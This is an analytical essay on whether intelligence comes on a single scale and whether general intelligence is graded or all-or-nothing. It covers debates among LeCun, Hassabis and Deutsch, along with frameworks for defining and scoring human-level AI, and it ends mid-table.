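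Their premise supports a partial order, in which only some pairs of minds can be ranked. They make one such ranking themselves when they write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly every plausible measure gives the same result, the comparison isn't arbitrary.

They claim only that a single scale loses a lot to the extent that abilities don't go together. To show that abilities are weakly correlated, they appeal to Gardner for people and to the uneven talents of animals. For people, the positive manifold, the tendency of those who do well on one mental test to do well on others, is strong evidence against this premise. The premise looks even weaker for current AI models, since Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests.

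The argument's premise is much more plausible for comparisons between kinds of mind, such as "human-level" and "dog-level", and these are the comparisons for which people most want a ranking. A general factor found within one kind of mind can't settle whether different kinds can be ranked on the same scale, and the analysis that covered both people and AI models needed four abilities instead of one.

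Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures, which is harder to defend. A different design is a good reason to expect different strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that machines will be worse than us at anything. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet it beats nearly everyone at every kind of sum it can do. An AI system could be just as unlike us and still outperform us at everything.

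### Larger than a person

The parody paper *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* pretends to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It argues that "human-level largeness" could mean height, weight or volume, and that people vary on all of these. Since there are infinitely many ways to measure size, it concludes, any future machine will surely be larger than us by some measures and smaller by others. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a July 2025 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, uses the parody against people who dismiss AGI because intelligence has many dimensions.

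The joke works because large machines exist. A cargo ship is larger than a person, even though there is no agreed definition of largeness. A comparison can be true when the quality being compared has many dimensions, no official weights and no exact threshold. The fact that intelligence has many dimensions therefore doesn't show that AI can't be smarter than people.

But a cargo ship is longer, taller, heavier and bulkier than any person, so it is clearly larger. A flagpole is taller than a hippopotamus but lighter, so which is larger depends on what we want to know. The parody shows that clear cases are possible, but not that today's AI is one of them.

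Measures of size are also physically connected in a way that mental abilities may not be. If you double an object's height and keep its shape and material the same, its weight goes up eightfold. Very tall things are therefore usually heavy, with exceptions such as flagpoles. No comparable law guarantees that a system that doubles its skill at chess will get better at finding its way around a kitchen.

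The newsletter handles uneven abilities by defining AGI as the point at which we can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than people. The date might be hard to pin down, but only in the way that it's hard to name the day on which a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. This is close to a definition by dominance, so it avoids the problem of how to weight different abilities. It also sets a very high bar. Halfway through, the author concedes that even an adult human isn't smarter than a chimpanzee in every way ("Ok, no") and switches to another test, based on what people can do overall. People can irrigate deserts, wipe out diseases and drive a car on the moon, and chimpanzees survive because we let them. By this test, the few things chimpanzees do better stop mattering past some point.

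The second test ranks minds by their power over the world, which makes it more useful to somebody worried about AI taking control. The ranking may be sound for that purpose, but whether a high position on some other scale leads to power is a separate question. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with our relation to a mouse. A critic quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of his book, asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice, yet mice have managed fine.

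The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped the author work out the argument, disagrees with the author in thinking that AI will always do some things that look incredibly dumb to us and are bad for it, however skilled it becomes. He expects capable systems to learn to work around their weaknesses, as people turn on the light in a dark room, but he thinks a system attempting something very ambitious will still get caught up in tasks it is bad at. If he is right, people may always be able to find deficiencies in AI, even when it is far more powerful than we are. He doesn't find this reassuring, since he thinks the danger from AI will be just as real but look weirder than most people imagine.

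The comparison with size doesn't support the claim the newsletter set out to defend, that human intelligence occupies a narrow band. A ship is larger than any person whether people differ a lot or a little in size, and we can't infer from this how long shipbuilders will take to get from one size to the next. By the end of the post, the author has mostly given up the claim and now thinks it matters little whether AI leaps over the human range or crosses it smoothly.

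### Are people general?

LeCun also objects to the single scale, because he denies that human-level intelligence is general. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he said the term AGI is a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". He later said on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence is "complete BS" and that our feeling of being general is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, which he said "we suck" at because we don't have the memory to search through the possible moves.

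Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X on 22 December that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He argued that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after the idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

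LeCun and his colleagues replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines and argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

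People can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. There are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits, for turning the answers to ten yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. With a hundred questions, writing down a typical rule would take about 10^30 bits, more than any brain or data centre could store. But the same is true of every physical system, so this can't show that people are narrower than anything else.

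Hassabis's definition has the opposite defect, because a huge variety of systems would tie. Given unlimited time and memory, a cheap home computer from the 1980s can run any program that a supercomputer can. Hassabis was talking about learning rather than running programs, but unlimited resources remove differences between learners too. A learner that needs a billion years to pick up chess would count as general alongside one that needs an afternoon. LeCun's standard would put all these systems close to zero, so neither standard helps to rank a person against a dog or a machine.

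In ordinary use, "general" means broad compared with other things, so the word fits people well even though they can't do everything. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports that many AI researchers and neuroscientists object to LeCun on these grounds, saying that people may not be the best at everything but are obviously generalists compared with a calculator.

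Chess supports this reading better than it supports LeCun's. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best player in history, is good only by human standards, since it isn't especially hard to write a program that beats him. This shows that people are far from the ceiling at chess, but the dispute was about how many things people can do, not how close they come to the ceiling at each. They also hold that people adapt brilliantly only within the range of tasks we evolved to address. Calculus and aircraft design don't seem to fit in that range, unless it is so wide that "specialised" loses most of its meaning.

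Although their dispute was heated, the two men weren't arguing about how good AI was. A month later at Davos, both maintained that the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Their views have since diverged. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* contrasts the optimism in its title with LeCun's suggestion that current language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training.

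LeCun has also said that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", which is a ranking that a thorough opponent of single scales might resist. Commenters in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* remark that most people would call such a machine AGI, and that his complaint is therefore mainly about the word. They have a point, because if a machine surpassed us in every domain we care to test ourselves in, we could rank it above us without a theory of general intelligence.

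### Adaptability in place of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues think the term "AGI" matters because researchers build towards whatever it describes. They sort definitions of it by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or the important part of what people can do. They require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and conclude that no well-known definition meets all three requirements. In their view, for example, OpenAI's is impossible to assess because the list of economically valuable jobs keeps growing, and Chollet's is inconsistent because he says himself that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

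Some of these verdicts are harsh, including the rejection of Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. Legg and Hutter proposed a measure, and a measure doesn't need a perfect score that any system can reach.

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI system can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that the proposal is close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, but they refuse to call SAI general and reject his view that people should be the benchmark.

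Proponents of specialisation say that one AI should fold our proteins and another should fold our laundry. Their case draws on biology, economics and machine learning. A species or firm that competes in many niches tends to lose each one to a specialist. In machine learning, training one model on several tasks can help if the tasks share structure, but it can hurt if they compete for the model's capacity. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that task.

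They allow an exception that greatly weakens the slogan. A combined system could match the specialists by sending each task to the right specialised part, and they note that some large models already route their inputs in a similar way. Using separate parts for proteins and laundry makes no difference to someone judging how capable the whole system is.

Speed of learning has one advantage over test marks as a measure. Time has a true zero and equal intervals, so it is meaningful to say that one system learned a task in half the time another took. This advantage shrinks when there are two tasks, because someone has to choose how to average the times and how much weight to give each task. Suppose one system learns chess in 1 hour and laundry in 100, and another takes 10 hours over each. By average time, the second is about five times as fast (10 hours against 50.5). If we average the logarithms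 instead, so that halving the time counts equally on any task, the two systems tie. If we then give chess more weight than laundry, the first system wins.

Goldfeder and colleagues leave that choice open. They restrict SAI's tasks beyond the human range to those with "utility", but say they haven't precisely defined utility or how to decide a task's importance. The candidates they mention include economic value and social agreement. They consider the matter largely separate from their argument, which is reasonable if the aim is to give engineers a direction. But it matters to anyone who wants to know which of two systems is more adaptable overall, because the answer can depend on the definition.

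Measuring learning in hours also hides the difference between learning quickly and learning from little experience, which Chollet's measure was designed to expose. A program might play ten million games against itself overnight and then beat every human. It learns quickly in hours but slowly in games, since a person would need several lifetimes to play that many. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome self-play and large-scale simulation as ways to surpass people, and they speak of both speed and efficiency under realistic limits on resources. Hours are probably the right measure where data are easy to generate. For a robot that has to learn by breaking real plates, the number of attempts matters too, and the system that looks more adaptable in a simulator may be less adaptable in a kitchen.

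## Whether general intelligence comes in degrees or is all-or-nothing

The Decoder quotes Hassabis as telling LeCun that people are general "in the Turing Machine sense". That kind of generality is all-or-nothing, because a machine either can carry out every possible computation in principle or it can't. LeCun was talking about an amount, the share of all tasks that people can handle in practice.

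### Thresholds in architecture, performance and effects

A threshold in architecture concerns what a system could compute or learn in principle. Suppose a machine reads a row of brackets one at a time and must report whether every opening bracket has a partner. If it has only ten internal states and no other memory, it will lose count once about ten brackets are open. Adding more states raises that limit but never removes it. A machine with a notepad can handle any number of brackets until it runs out of paper, so it differs in kind from the first machine.

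A performance threshold concerns what a system can do now, and someone usually has to choose where to set it. The essay *AGI is Here* calls recent models "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough to deserve the label. It judges models by four criteria and allows that the announcement could perhaps have come earlier, with models that were worse on all four. The threshold is like an exam's pass mark. Pupils who score 49 and 51 per cent get different results, although there is no sudden change in how pupils think at 50.

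A threshold in effects is a point where a small gain in capability changes the world a great deal. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI capability will lead to such sudden impacts. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), their reason is that the effects depend on how AI spreads over the long term. Helen Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, advises anyone who uses "AGI" to predict a sudden change to name the milestone they expect to cause it. One of her examples is AI that does all the work of AI research, which could then speed up its own improvement.

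Evidence for one of these thresholds isn't necessarily evidence for another. For example, a system could transform an economy without any special architecture, while one with a fully general architecture could do nothing useful for years.

### The case for all-or-nothing

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove for humans as well as for machines. His reasoning is that all thinking is computation, and any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he uses the same principle to conclude that AGI must be possible, since a computer can in principle imitate whatever a brain does.

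Some people suspect that there are ideas we could never grasp, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that we could grasp even ideas that an alien had special hardware for. He argues that a computer could work out which signals the hardware would send and then send the same ones to a human brain.

That covers only hardware. Deutsch's threshold for general intelligence lies in software, in the ability to create explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, reports that he claimed in an earlier book that people can explain anything that can be explained. On this view, a mind either has the ability to create explanations or lacks it.

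In a literacy survey, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored in the lowest band. These people can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says they could in principle, unless they have brain damage. He attributes the difference to software, which includes culture and what people want to learn. He compares their case to that of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work.

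Patel objects that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that parents may respond to some trait in children that nobody has measured. This is possible, but it is a weak reply to a strong correlation. His main argument doesn't depend on it, because two people could differ genetically in speed and memory, and so in IQ, while having the same range in principle.

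The LessWrong post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that general intelligence is binary and that nearly all people have it. It says they share the same general algorithm but differ in how much working memory they have, how often they use the algorithm, how skilfully they direct it, and how easily their instincts override it.

The post gives two precedents for a powerful ability being all-or-nothing. In computation, a system that falls just short of universality can't do what a universal one can. In probability theory, a few reasonable requirements leave only one correct way to reason from uncertain evidence. Intelligence might be similar because the world is bigger than any mind in it, so a mind has to summarise. For instance, it might treat thousands of traders as a market, which follows its own rules. Nobody can know in advance what the next summary will look like,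 so a mind that copes with the whole world must be able to work with any of them.

In the comments, the author gives an example. Suppose you forget everything about noughts and crosses, and someone tells you the rules and gives you an hour to prepare for a match against a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily. You wouldn't have to play thousands of practice games in your head, because you could tell from the rules that the centre square is worth taking. The author thinks other animals can't do this. An animal learns what a new fruit is and whether to eat it at the same time, by tasting it.

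### A threshold that animals may already have passed

A commenter under the *Least Forgiving Take* post accepts that computation has a sharp threshold but points out how low it is. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. Its rules fit in a table with eight entries, yet it can carry out any computation. The clear threshold in architecture is the one in the bracket example, where a machine with fixed control rules gains a memory it can read and write. Computers crossed that threshold decades ago, and many animals seem to have both control and memory. If those animals are past the threshold too, it can't be what separates us from them.

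Strictly speaking, universality requires unlimited memory, which no brain or laptop has. The post says people can get round this with pen and paper. But writing is only about five thousand years old, so if universality depended on it, people before then would have been no more universal than chimpanzees.

The author's better reply is that a general intelligence needs more than memory and control. It also needs a way of planning that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. The commenter answers that animals also form abstract ideas and plan with them, and that nobody can explain the rules of a game to a creature that has no language. On that account, the match against the machine tests language as much as planning.

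The universality of computers also doesn't show that the ability to explain is all-or-nothing, so Deutsch needs a separate reason for that claim. A universal computer can run any program it is given, but an explainer has to come up with the explanation. One contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines having learned, as a small child, the few symbol rules that all computation needs. He could then have carried out any computation without knowing why he was doing it. The ability to explain might also be partial, so that a mind could be good at explaining machines but hopeless at explaining other minds.

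The evidence that people are universal is at best suggestive. *Least Forgiving Take* argues that if minds were just collections of special skills, we would often see octopuses do clever things for reasons we couldn't work out. We can usually work out why an animal did something, which is good evidence that we understand more than octopuses do, but doesn't show that we understand everything. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that people can't check for an idea they are unable to think of.

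It is also unclear how anyone would detect the threshold in a machine. If you tell a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask it to add 3, it answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. The *Least Forgiving Take* argues that the model is only putting a new item into a slot that training had already prepared, and that the same trick, at higher levels of abstraction, could explain everything the models of the time did. Even playing a new game well wouldn't prove much, because the game might resemble familiar ones.

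The author considers training a model only on what people knew up to some date and testing whether it can make later discoveries. One problem the author sees is that a small discovery might only require combining known ideas, while a large one would take a genius, and most people aren't geniuses. Another commenter thinks some test should still be possible, and suggests removing a whole scientific field from the training data to see whether the model can reinvent it. David Deutsch doubts that anyone can test for AGI the way they test software. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would be convinced by a model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem. But nearly everyone alive would fail that test too, so failing it can't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

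### The case for degrees

If intelligence is success at achieving goals in different environments, as Legg and Hutter and Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it, generality comes in degrees almost automatically. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat generality as a matter of degree in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* because they want to forecast AI systems' effects on society, and a system's breadth matters for that forecast. They propose five levels of generality above zero, building on Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*.

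| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to similar ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several areas that call for different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most areas of human thinking | None given |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None given |

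The levels are easy to use but coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a level, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher on the other three qualities they consider, including the complexity of the goals it can pursue. The results also depend on what counts as an area. If reading a road and predicting what pedestrians will do counted as different areas, Waymo's car could move from G.2 to G.3 without changing at all. The levels are thresholds drawn on a graded quantity, like the pass mark in *AGI is Here*.

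Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives a different reason for thinking that general intelligence comes in degrees. He compares it to a biological species. Members of a species share many features, and causes such as common ancestry and interbreeding keep those features together, but a species has no sharp boundary, as hybrids show. Philosophers call this a homeostatic property cluster. Reynolds argues that general intelligence is likewise a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them working together. For example, a person whose working memory suffers under stress can rely on long-term knowledge.

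Reynolds treats persistence as part of intelligence. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on a reasoning test, then 30 per cent on similar problems the next day, after its session has ended. Reynolds says the first result "looked like reasoning but behaved like caching", or storing answers for quick reuse. He proposes three measures of stability: whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same when conditions change, whether it retains what someone taught it in an earlier session, and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts.

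To measure how stable a system's pattern of abilities is, testers correlate its scores on ten abilities before and after a change in conditions. They average the correlations, using a standard transformation, and convert the result r to a scale from 0 to 1 with (1 + r) ÷ 2. An unchanged pattern gets 1, an unrelated one gets 0.5, and a reversed one gets 0. If every score halved, the pattern would stay the same and the system would still get 1, so testers also have to look at the scores themselves.

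Reynolds also wants abilities that support the others to count for more, and says that a system that can't store new memories lacks something essential. But his example weights make storing memories count for less than equal weights would. If ten abilities have equal weight, a system with full marks on everything except storing memories, where it gets zero, scores 90 out of 100. Reynolds gives storage 7 per cent, so the same system scores 93. He calls the weights illustrative, and different ones would help a little, but a weighted total can't treat any ability as essential, because high marks elsewhere always make up for part of the loss. His stability measures handle the problem much better, because a system that never retains anything scores zero for retention.

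### Four hard cases

Applying these theories to unusual minds shows where they part. The table gives the verdict that each seems to imply.

| Case | All-or-nothing | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels | Reynolds's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal but extremely slow reasoner | General | Near zero, because it finishes nothing | High, if testers wait for it |
| A vast look-up table of good answers | Not general | As high as its answers allow | Weak, because it learns nothing |
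| A young child | General | Perhaps G.3 | Partial, with strong learning |
| A chimpanzee | Not general for Deutsch, but general if memory and control are enough | Perhaps G.3 | Partial |

Suppose the slow reasoner plans by checking every possible sequence of 30 actions, with ten choices at each step. At a billion plans a second, checking all 10^30 plans would take about 32 trillion years, over two thousand times the age of the universe. The reasoner is general in principle because it would eventually find the best plan, but it would be too slow to win any game against a dog.

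Defenders of the all-or-nothing view say that general minds differ only in resources, but those resources determine what a slow reasoner can do in practice. The *Least Forgiving Take* itself quotes a remark that some universal methods would need computers bigger than the universe. Chollet's formula doesn't account for slowness either, because it divides by prior knowledge and experience but not by time. A slow reasoner could therefore score very well if it needed few examples.

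The look-up table, on which Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet, could reach G.5 if it were big enough, but no one could build it. A table with a reply to every possible 100-word message, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, would need 10^300 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that performs as well must work out its answers from something much smaller. This weakens the claim that language models just fill slots, since a method that handles enormous numbers of new cases from a limited store is already doing some of what we mean by reasoning. *Least Forgiving Take* concedes that filling slots could lead to full general intelligence "in the limit", though perhaps only with prohibitive resources.

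Young children are the best case for the all-or-nothing view. Putting a five-year-old on the same level as ChatGPT-3.5 ignores the many new kinds of task the child will go on to learn. Deutsch argues that children must be highly creative and critical from the start, because otherwise they could never work out what other people mean and learn to talk. But newborns don't seem to explain anything, while five-year-olds explain a lot. If general intelligence switches on at some moment in between, parents don't notice it. The *Least Forgiving Take* could still be right if the algorithm starts out weak and grows, but then nearly everything we can observe about a child's progress is a matter of degree.

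### The gap between people and chimpanzees

The main evidence that there is a natural threshold comes from comparing people with chimpanzees. The two had a common ancestor some six or seven million years ago, and their brains have much the same parts, yet only people have built cities and spacecraft. Evolution had little time to produce dozens of separate new abilities, so perhaps it produced one ability that is useful for everything.

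Critics in the comments on the *Least Forgiving Take* attribute the gap to language and culture. In their view, people and other animals learn in similar ways, but people can pass on what they learn. Most of what an engineer knows came from somebody else. An engineer therefore has the benefit of thousands of years of other people's discoveries, while a chimpanzee in a forest has had very little such help.

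Prehistory fits this explanation well. According to Deutsch, early people spent hundreds of thousands of years in "near stasis", with hardly any change in a lifetime. He concludes that the benefits of invention can't have driven the evolution of the human brain, because in a typical generation nobody benefited from an invention. People benefited instead from being able to preserve useful knowledge, such as how to make fire, by copying others and understanding what they were trying to do. Even Deutsch, a leading defender of the all-or-nothing view, therefore gives culture a central role in his account.

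His explanation of the stasis is more doubtful. He thinks early societies trained almost every child never to want anything new, and he infers this mainly from the lack of progress it is supposed to explain. A simpler possibility is that groups lost techniques about as fast as they found them. A small invented model shows how much this could matter.

Suppose a group starts with 100 techniques. Each generation passes on 90 per cent of them and invents one new technique for every ten that survive. The total is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 each generation, so after 500 generations less than one technique is left. If people copy slightly better and pass on 92 per cent, the factor becomes 1.012, and after 500 generations the group has about 39,000 techniques. In real life other limits would restrict this growth, but a small difference in how well a species copies could determine whether it ever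 builds a civilisation.

There would then be a threshold in effects without any threshold in architecture. This also answers part of the reply in the *Least Forgiving Take*, which says that if culture needed nothing special, many more species should have reached the level of early humans. It answers this because species that fell just short would have accumulated almost no culture.

The model doesn't show that the difference between us and chimpanzees is small. Culture can't fully explain the gap, because pet dogs grow up surrounded by conversation and never learn to talk. Something about the learner matters too. The author says this is the general algorithm, and that explaining the gap by language therefore amounts to explaining it by general intelligence. But a capacity for language could have developed gradually from better memory, better copying and more interest in what others are thinking.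 We can't tell from the size of the gap which of these happened. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could install the program, in which case the gap isn't in the hardware.

### Sudden success at a task

Recent AI results show a pattern that looks like a threshold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes "a more binary-like pattern" in leading models. Once a model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in the games it could solve.

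This remark is about individual games, and a game can have a sharp threshold for reasons specific to that game. For example, a player may wander around until they realise that a key opens a door, and then go straight for the key. Steady improvement at each step of a task can also produce a jump in success at the whole task. If a task has 30 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will succeed in about 4 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed in about 74 per cent.

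If scores on a hundred games each jump suddenly at a different point, the total still rises smoothly. With the benchmark's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent depending on how much it was set to reason, so a single model can score at many levels between failure and success. For all the scores to jump together, the games would have to depend on one missing ability, and anyone who believes in a threshold would need to show that they do.

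ARC Prize describes Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but doesn't call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world mostly lacks. Ability could also grow smoothly during development and still seem to jump between releases, because the public sees only the finished models.

### What each view makes of "dog-level"

If Deutsch is right, dogs have no general intelligence, so "dog-level" can't be a degree of it. In his interview with Patel, he says that a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest relies on a very sophisticated inborn program, beyond anything in robotics at the time. But he doesn't consider the wolf creative, because another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. He adds that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no idea of making things temporarily worse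 to escape. An engineer could still try to build a robot that runs through a forest as well as a wolf, but for Deutsch, succeeding would not be progress towards AGI, however hard it was.

If the threshold is as low as the commenter thinks, dogs would be fully general in architecture, as we are, and "dog-level" could refer only to their memory, speed or knowledge, not to a degree of generality. On either version of the all-or-nothing view, then, it is a mistake to say that a machine has a third of a person's general intelligence because it has reached the level of a dog.

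If generality comes in degrees, "dog-level" might name a real amount, but only after somebody has said what the degrees measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top two levels count areas of human thinking, so a dog can't reach them however many other things it does well. A dog would rank differently on a list that included tracking by smell and reading another dog's intentions. On Reynolds's account, the measure would be how well a dog's abilities hold up under stress and whether it keeps what it learns, which researchers could test without asking the dog to do anything human. But a dog and a machine could be equally stable and good at entirely different things, so "dog-level" would still need a list of abilities.

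## Human-level as a target for AI

"Human-level" should be easier to define than "dog-level", since people can take most of the tests given to AI systems, but it is still ambiguous because people vary widely and nobody is good at everything. Anyone who says that a system has reached human level has chosen which people to compare it with, which tasks to use and how to combine the results, even if they don't say so.

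Whether an AI counts as human-level can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checked this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on human psychometrics or skill-acquisition efficiency did not, and the economic ones could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

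How human-level AI is defined can change a forecast by decades. In a survey of experts that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The experts gave full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. Those dates look very late now, but the 69-year gap is still striking, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Much of the gap probably comes from asking about tasks in one question and jobs in the other.

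### Three definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform "humans" at most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify which humans. Outperforming the best heart surgeons would be a far greater achievement than outperforming the average person at heart surgery. "Most" is also ambiguous. If a system did better than people in 60 per cent of occupations, but those occupations paid only 40 per cent of all wages, it would meet the definition when measured by occupations but not when measured by wages. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart add in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that defining AGI by paid work assumes that other work is less valuable.

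Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* rates skill and breadth separately. A "Competent AGI" would match at least the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. The comparison group of skilled adults changes with the task, so the system has to match the median translator at translating and the median accountant at accounting, which no single person does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find it mysterious that physical tasks are excluded, since these are no harder to test than other tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once proposed such a test, in which a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee.

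Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* separates skill from breadth by contrasting pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. This distinction allows Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google to conclude that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, several years before OpenAI's announcement.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fix all three choices. It defines AGI as AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as skilled in each. The comparison is with one such adult, not with the combined knowledge of all of them.

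| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | Better at most of it |
| *Levels of AGI* ("Competent") | The median skilled adult at each task | Non-physical tasks | Good enough at most of them |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten domains of human ability | An equally weighted average, with AGI at 100 per cent |

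### Ten domains with equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century of factor analysis. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory. Each domain is worth 10 points, and the paper describes tasks for each that anyone could give to an AI system and mark by hand.

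| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
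| Long-term memory storage | Recall what you discussed with someone yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way out of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 in seven domains and level in the other three, so we can say it is ahead without choosing how to weight them. But the weights affect how far GPT-5 was from human level. Someone who cared only about mathematics would have said it had reached human level, while someone who cared only about storing memories would have said it had made no progress towards it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

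The list of domains is also open to dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published their own list of ten faculties in March 2026. It includes attention and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several domains, so a system with very poor social skills might lose a whole domain on DeepMind's list but only a few points on theirs. Factor analysis can't settle which list suits a machine, because it describes how people differ from one another.

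The threshold of 100 per cent is also very demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not merely someone with a degree. Many well-educated adults would fall short on rhythm, mental rotation or calculus, and so would not quite count as human-level.

### When an average hides a zero

As with Reynolds's weighted total, high scores in some domains can make up for a missing ability in another. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in storing memories has an arithmetic mean of 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a total "could be misleading" and recommend publishing the capability profile too. They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with averaging the scores.

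The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, penalizes low scores more than the arithmetic mean does. A single zero makes the product zero, so a system with nine scores of 100 and one of 0 gets 0 instead of 90. Either mean reaches 100 only if the system scores 100 in every domain, so the dispute is about how to describe systems that fall short of the target.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines lenient and strict averages in one number. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent, p, where each s is the score in one domain:

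mean = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores even more. For two scores of 100 and 25, the three means are 62.5, 50 and 40. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, so a system does well only if its abilities are high and even.

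| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
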